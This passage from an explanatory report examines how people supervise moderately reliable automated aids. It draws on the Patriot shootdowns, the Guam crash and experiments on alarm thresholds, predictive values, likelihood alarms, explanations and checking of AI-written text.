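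*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (UK Ministry of Defence, 2004) reports that the Patriot system's computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The computer's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from all over the world instead of the threat from Iraq. The Patriot crew checked the classification by sending the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

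The investigators criticised the conditions in which the crew worked. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited what the crew could learn from other units. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system, but had not concentrated on teaching them to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

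On 2 April, the Patriot system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and its missiles shot the aircraft down, killing the pilot. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the system's record in *Patriot System Performance* (2005). Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently all successfully, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. With so many friendly flights and so few missiles, even a very low misclassification rate could produce as many false alarms as true ones. The board found that the system operated largely automatically, in a way suited to heavy missile attacks, and recommended giving operators more control.

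John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the US Army's response to the shootdowns, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the crews had trusted the automation uncritically and in effect handed control to it. Many accounts of automation bias now use the shootdowns as an example. The official findings support part of this, since the army had taught crews to trust the system, but they don't establish that the crew that shot down the Tornado gave the classification more weight than their information justified. Someone who believes that a missile is a minute away, and whose only quick check seems to confirm it, has good reason to fire. The crew's mistake was believing that such an alarm was probably true, and neither their training nor their display gave them much reason to doubt it.

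In both the shootdowns and the heart-sound experiment, people followed a failing aid after receiving misleading information about its accuracy. But the published findings don't include a count of friendly aircraft that the system misclassified and crews spared, so nobody can say whether Patriot crews usually followed wrong classifications or did so only in these cases.

### An altitude warning that nobody received

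On 6 August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801, a Boeing 747, descended too early on its approach to Guam's airport and hit a hill about three miles short of it, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The FAA's radar system there could warn controllers when an aircraft flew too low, but the FAA had disabled the warning across nearly all of the system's coverage area, out to 54 nautical miles, to stop nuisance alerts.

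In *Controlled Flight Into Terrain* (2000), its report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board calculated that the warning would have appeared about 64 seconds before impact if it had not been disabled, early enough for the controller to alert the crew. The board gave the main cause as the captain's poor execution of the approach and the other crew members' failure to monitor it, and listed the disabled warning as a contributing factor. These findings don't support calling the crash a case of alarm fatigue, because the controller on duty had no warning to ignore.

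Officials and researchers have since disagreed about how much to suppress such warnings. Allendoerfer and colleagues report that in 2000 the NTSB recommended smaller suppression zones. They consider this reasonable because a miss is much worse than a false alarm, but argue that too many nuisance alerts may be the greater danger because controllers become desensitised to them. Their evidence for desensitisation comes mostly from other fields, and Wickens and colleagues found no sign of it in responses to conflict alerts. Altitude warnings could be different, since en-route controllers took no recorded action on 91 percent of them. The Guam case doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because almost total suppression there removed useful warnings along with useless ones, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues want to suppress warnings only where nuisance alerts are common.

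Controllers often know where those places are. In one recording, a pilot asks why correctly flown approaches to an airport set off low-altitude alerts. The controller explains that the system has the wrong altitudes programmed for the area, that controllers must pass on the alerts anyway, and that they don't know whether anyone will fix it.

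## Designs tested for moderately reliable aids

The controller in that recording had to work with settings someone else had chosen. Designers and the organisations that buy their aids decide where to set the threshold, what the supervisor sees, and which cases reach the supervisor. They can change all three without improving the detector.

### Where to set the threshold

Suppose an aid with a d′ of 1.5 screens 1,000 cases a day, 20 of which contain a signal. A supervisor checks only the cases that raise an alarm, and each check takes five minutes. The designer can set the aid to catch 90 percent of signals or 60 percent.

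| | Catches 90% | Catches 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Signals caught | 18 | 12 |
| Signals missed | 2 | 8 |
| False alarms | 405 | 104 |
| PPV | 4% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 59% | 89% |
| Checking time | 35 hours | 10 hours |

The lower threshold finds six more signals a day but adds about 25 hours of checking, or roughly four hours per extra signal. As the threshold drops, the checking needed to find one more signal rises from about two hours at the stricter setting to about nine when the aid catches 90 percent of signals. A designer who knew how bad a miss was could keep lowering the threshold until finding another signal was no longer worth the extra checking. Accuracy would be a poor guide, because the stricter setting scores 30 points higher even though it misses four times as many signals.

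The lower threshold also helps only if someone has time to check the extra alarms. A supervisor can make 120 checks in ten hours. At the stricter setting, that is enough to check every alarm and find 12 signals. At the lower setting, the supervisor can check little more than a quarter of the alarms and finds about five signals, unless they can tell which alarms are more likely to be true. An understaffed organisation that lowers the threshold to be safe may therefore catch fewer signals.

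These numbers are compatible with the cockpit experiments by Wickens and Colcombe, in which a lower threshold seemed to help. In those experiments, about 70 percent of the alarms were true, and the pilots could check an aircraft on a display in front of them.

### Telling supervisors how good the aid is

Supervisors have to know how far to believe each verdict, whatever the aid's threshold. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) studied an aid that labelled soldiers "friendly" or "unknown". The "friendly" label was always right, but a soldier labelled "unknown" could be a friend, an enemy or neutral. The researchers told half the participants the aid's PPV, which improved their trust and reliance, according to *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019).

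Du and colleagues then compared different ways of describing the same aid. They had 60 students do the simulated drone task that Schuler also used, with one aid that was 74 percent accurate and another that was 90 percent accurate. One group was told each aid's overall accuracy, another its predictive values, and a third its hit and correct rejection rates. The experimenters explained the figures and had everyone work through an example, but did not say that 30 percent of cases contained a threat.

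| What the group knew | 74% aid | Silences followed without checking | 90% aid | Silences followed without checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 74% | 47% | 90% | 80% |
| PPV and NPV | 54% and 92% | 84% | 78% and 97% | 91% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 93% and 89% | 60% |

Students who knew the aid's predictive values came closest to the best strategy, which was to accept every silence from the aid without checking. Even with the weaker aid, checking a silence could gain at most 0.4 points on average, while Schuler estimated that each check in this task lost about 4 points.

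The other two groups may have treated the number they had as the chance that silence was justified. Six figures could have been read this way (69, 74, 89, 90, 92 and 97 percent), and the higher the figure, the more often students followed the aid's silences, from 38 percent of the time at the lowest figure to 91 percent at the highest. To work out the true NPV of 92 percent from a correct rejection rate of 69 percent, a student would have had to estimate the base rate and apply Bayes' theorem while flying a drone.

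The description made no reliable difference to trust ratings or to how students treated alarms. All three groups checked alarms often, and some students said they found the tracking task boring and preferred to look at the pictures. Students who knew only the hit and correct rejection rates had the lowest total scores, by about 0.6 to 1 point out of a possible 15, but those given predictive values did not score reliably higher than those given overall accuracy. The difference between these last two groups would probably be larger with rarer signals, because overall accuracy would then be even less informative about alarms.

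Experience did not correct the misunderstanding. Schuler reanalysed the data and found that the number of students in the third group who checked nearly every silence from the weaker aid had risen from 6 to 11 out of 20 by the second half. In the group that knew the predictive values, 14 of 20 were by then following nearly every silence from that aid, and 11 were checking nearly every alarm.

Schuler's own experiment, with 78 students and a 70 percent accurate aid, also tested the format of the predictive values. Some students saw them as percentages, some saw them as frequencies (3 out of 4 instead of 75 percent), and some did not see them. By the last quarter, 10 of the 26 students with frequencies went along with the aid nearly every time it gave no alarm, compared with 5 of those with percentages and 4 of those with no figures. Total scores did not differ reliably, perhaps because feedback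 after each trial let the students without figures catch up. Supervisors who rarely learn whether the aid was right have more to gain from seeing the predictive values.

They also have more to lose from a wrong figure, such as the one given to the doctors in the heart-sound trial. Predictive values depend on the base rate, so each workplace needs its own figures. If only 2 percent of cases contained a threat, the PPV of Du and colleagues' weaker aid would be about 5 percent instead of 54 percent.

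### Alarms with more than two levels

Predictive values describe an aid's alarms as a group, while a likelihood alarm also shows the aid's confidence in each case. In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) used a 70 percent accurate aid in a simulated subway checkpoint where 30 of every 100 bags contained a forbidden item. The table shows what the confidence information adds for this aid.

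| Message | Bags | Share with a forbidden item |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: "Danger" | 42 | 50% |
| Two levels: "Safe" | 58 | 16% |
| Four levels: "Danger" | 13 | 69% |
| Four levels: "Warning" | 29 | 41% |
| Four levels: "Possible safe" | 35 | 20% |
| Four levels: "Safe" | 23 | 9% |

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz argued for alarms of this kind in 1988, and experiments since then have had mixed results. Swanson (2010) reviewed the early results in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*. In a cockpit experiment by Bustamante, likelihood alarms made decisions more accurate, especially under high workload. Drivers in a simulator did better when a skid warning was louder for greater danger, partly because a warning of constant loudness made them react abruptly. In another experiment, likelihood alarms improved decisions only when the aid tended towards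 false alarms, and Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit.

Swanson's experiment had 115 students look for an abnormal cell among five shapes. Some worked alone, and others had an aid with a sensitivity (d′) of 2 that gave a yes/no verdict on every image and was right 84 percent of the time. Three other groups had equally sensitive aids that gave no verdict on uncertain images, which made up 18, 36 or 53 percent of the total. These aids were right 90, 94 or 96 percent of the time on the rest. Students with aids outperformed those without, but the aids that withheld verdicts were not reliably better than the yes/no aid, and how often they withheld them made no reliable difference.

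Such results may arise partly because complete scores offer little gain over yes/no verdicts. With perfect use of the information available, the supervisor with a d′ of 1.5 from the earlier examples could be right 81 percent of the time with yes/no verdicts from Schuler's detector and 83 percent with complete scores. An experiment with 23 people in each group would easily miss a difference of two points.

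Likelihood alarms should help more when supervisors can't check everything. In the threshold example, someone with ten hours could start with the highest scores and find about 12 signals, even if the aid was set to catch 90 percent. This would fit Bustamante's finding that the benefit was greatest when people were busy.

Zhou's experiment suggests that likelihood alarms may worsen detection when the aid is highly accurate. Eighteen graduate students, six for each level of reliability, searched X-ray images with aids that were 70, 80 or 90 percent accurate. With two-level alarms, students' d′ rose with the aid's accuracy. With four-level likelihood alarms, it was highest at 80 percent and fell to 1.87 at 90 percent, below the aid's own 2.56.

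The students must have overruled many confident messages, because doubt about the hesitant ones alone can't explain a fall this large. The 90 percent aid gave a hesitant message for only 16 of every 100 bags, and a student who followed every confident message and tossed a coin for the rest would have had a d′ of about 2.4. Perhaps the hesitant messages made the students doubt the aid in general, but with six people in the group, one or two poor performers could also have produced the result.

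Zhou concludes that the type of alarm should depend on the aid's reliability. The evidence for using likelihood alarms with weak aids is especially thin. At 70 percent reliability, students rated likelihood alarms as more competent and said in interviews that they wanted the extra information, but neither the ratings nor the students' performance differed reliably from those with two-level alarms. Zhou also excluded a participant for doing worse than the aid alone, although that was one of the outcomes the experiment needed to detect.

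### Pointing and explaining

An aid can also show where the signal is, which speeds up a search but may discourage people from looking closely. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, had 56 students wear augmented-reality headsets and search a room for one of 48 objects built from toy bricks. The headset displayed an arrow pointing to the object, a map marking its position, or a picture of it. For half the students, the aid was wrong on 17 percent of trials. On those trials the room held a lookalike instead of the object, so the right answer was to report the object missing.

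When the aid was right, students were correct 89 percent of the time with the arrow and 80 percent with the picture. When it was wrong, they were correct 13 percent of the time with the arrow and 43 percent with the picture. If people behaved the same way at other levels of reliability, the arrow would produce more correct answers than the picture only if the aid was right more than about 77 percent of the time. Students were also much faster with the arrow than with the picture, which made them slower than they were without help.

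This comparison favours the picture, though, because the picture still showed the right object on the trials that counted as errors, whereas the arrow pointed students to the wrong one. Each student also saw only two errors with each kind of help. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that people inspect an object more carefully when they have to compare it with something than when an arrow already points to it.

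Designers can encourage comparison by showing how the aid reached its verdict. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) tested this with 193 people, using an aid that recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles for a mission. The aid was 65 or 90 percent reliable. Participants decided whether to accept its plan and whether its information was accurate.

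All participants saw the aid's scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could spot each vehicle. Half also saw which hazards, such as thunderstorms, the aid had included and how much each had changed a score. A map showed the actual hazards, so if the aid had overlooked a storm, participants with the fuller display could notice that the storm's symbol was missing from it.

With the simpler display, participants recognised correct plans less often when the aid was 65 percent reliable than when it was 90 percent reliable. With the fuller display, this difference disappeared. On average, the fuller display raised the rate at which participants accepted correct plans and judged their information correctly from 88 to 94 percent. It also cut the time for a correct decision from 18 to 13.5 seconds.

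But the fuller display did not help people reject wrong plans. People using the 90 percent aid rejected 65 percent of wrong plans with the fuller display and 67 percent with the simpler one. People using the 65 percent aid with the fuller display rejected 76 percent. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people stopped examining the details once the aid seemed dependable. The 90 percent aid gave inaccurate information on only 12 of 120 missions, so the rejection rates with that aid are imprecise.

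The fuller display probably worked because it gave people something to check against the map. A written explanation may only make a verdict more persuasive, as in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues.

### Judging before seeing the verdict

Supervisors who answer before they see the aid's verdict have to examine the evidence for themselves. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that requiring an initial decision can reduce over-reliance. But Swanson reports that in a 1992 experiment by Balzer and colleagues, showing people the aid's diagnosis after they had made their own did not significantly improve their performance. Both results make sense if people tend to keep their first answer, since they then take less of the aid's advice, good or bad. Judging first did not protect the doctors in the heart-sound trial from a failing AI.

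Judging first also takes longer. In the threshold example, judging all 1,000 cases at five minutes each would take 83 hours a day, compared with 35 hours for checking the alarms at the lower threshold. Judging first therefore suits jobs in which someone inspects every case anyway, as radiologists do in the German mammography programme.

### Fixed responses to alarms

Where most alarms are false, an organisation can instead tell supervisors exactly what to do after an alarm. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* recommends clear instructions whenever the PPV is below 0.5, because screeners ignored many true alarms from a detector with a PPV of 0.3. The experiment varied the detectors but not the instructions, so it did not test whether clear instructions help.

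Automatic referral goes further by sending every bag with an alarm to a second search. Screeners then can't clear a bag in which the detector has found a bomb, but the airport also has to search every bag with a false alarm. At the false alarm rates of current cabin-bag detectors, that is 60 to 200 searches for every 1,000 harmless bags. The extra searches are worthwhile if screeners can't tell true alarms from false ones by looking at the image, but if they can, automatic referral wastes their skill. Screeners are still needed to find guns, knives and the bombs that the detector misses.

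A fixed rule works only as well as the settings behind it. For example, a fixed rule required the air traffic controller to pass on alerts that were based on the wrong altitudes.

Zhou tested the opposite arrangement, in which the aid hid every bag it classified as safe and students checked only the bags it flagged. The 70 percent aid hid 9 of every 30 forbidden items, and students considered the arrangement unacceptable. The 90 percent aid hid 3 of every 30, and students rated the arrangement above both other kinds of alarm. An operator at a real checkpoint who worried about misses would probably rate it lower.

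### Helping people check what an AI has written

Fact-checking an AI's text is also a detection task, with false statements as the signal. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model. Specially trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web for evidence, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict among the usable runs. The AI's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with this verdict.

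The AI judged 87.7 percent of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for individual online workers. But when its confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, and a majority vote of the workers was right 71.3 percent of the time. By giving those 280 sentences to people and leaving the other 1,638 to the AI, Jain and colleagues raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. (They chose the cutoff using the same sentences, so this gain may be slightly too high.)

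Dividing the sentences this way made a good aid only moderately reliable for the people who received the doubtful ones. The AI was wrong on four in ten of those sentences, so its overall accuracy of 87.7 percent would have badly misled them.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on separate groups, with a tenth group working alone. The table shows how often individual workers were right about the 280 doubtful sentences.

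| What workers saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

(The 45 percent is a rough calculation from the other figures.)

Workers who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts recognised its correct answers most often, but they did much worse than unaided workers when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence did better than unaided workers when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

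The study measured over-reliance against the unaided group, but its measure of under-reliance has no such baseline. That measure counts every wrong answer workers gave when the AI was right, even if they never saw the AI's verdict.

The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If workers responded to a better AI as they did to this one, adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts to the evidence would help more than evidence alone once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues observed that some other kinds of help did better than evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident.

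Adding the AI's confidence to its verdict did not prevent over-reliance, and paying workers a bonus for accuracy did not reduce over-reliance on the AI's reasoning and verdicts. In the debate version, workers saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. This avoided over-reliance, but only 65 percent of their answers were right, and they may have ignored the arguments. The debate had twice as much text as any other version, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

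The advantage of showing only evidence is less certain than the table suggests. This was the only kind of help that reliably beat working alone, but it did not reliably beat the version with reasoning and verdicts. With nine kinds of help tested, one might also look better by chance.

In a follow-up, taking the majority vote of workers who saw evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3 percent. But people from the earlier experiments could take part again, so practice probably explains some of the gain. In a later round, workers without help judged 74 percent of the doubtful sentences correctly, up from 67 percent, and evidence no longer made a reliable difference. Showing workers everything, including verdicts and confidence, reduced their accuracy to 70 percent. An organisation that chooses a display by testing it on beginners may therefore have to test it again once its users have gained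 experience.

### Dividing the work

When signals are rare, a moderately reliable aid is better for ruling out cases than for justifying action. At the lower threshold in the earlier example, the aid gives no alarm in 577 cases a day, and only 2 of them contain a signal. But for half of its alarms to be true, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the aid caught only about 7 percent of signals. An organisation that can tolerate two misses a day could therefore skip human checks on cases without an alarm, but a person should check each alarm before it triggers any expensive or disruptive action.

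Making checks quicker can help more than moving the threshold. If each check took one minute instead of five, the supervisor could check all 423 alarms at the lower threshold in about seven hours and find 18 signals. With five-minute checks at the higher threshold, the supervisor would take longer and find only 12.

Every kind of help with checking that Jain and colleagues tested made workers slower, and search results alone slowed them most. In the follow-up, workers completed about 15 ratings an hour, and each sentence needed five or six. By a rough calculation, they spent 100 hours to get 69 more sentences right than the AI alone, or about an hour and a half for each. That may be worthwhile for sentences used to test or train an AI, but hardly for checking every answer it gives.

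Someone also has to track the aid's performance. Supervisors who record the result of every check will soon know the PPV, but they won't know how many signals the aid misses. If the aid at the stricter setting began to catch 40 percent of signals instead of 60, true alarms would fall from 12 to 8 a day, the same drop as if signals had become a third rarer.

The supervisor can distinguish between these explanations by checking a random sample of the cases the aid didn't flag. Checking 50 a day takes about four hours, and a month of checks should turn up about 20 signals if the aid has become worse and about 9 if signals have become rarer. Planting test signals, as airports do with projected threats, is faster. With 20 a day, the aid would catch about 84 in a week if it was still working normally and about 56 if it had declined. However, the test signals have to resemble real ones, and they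 won't show whether the aid misses a new kind of threat that nobody thought to include.
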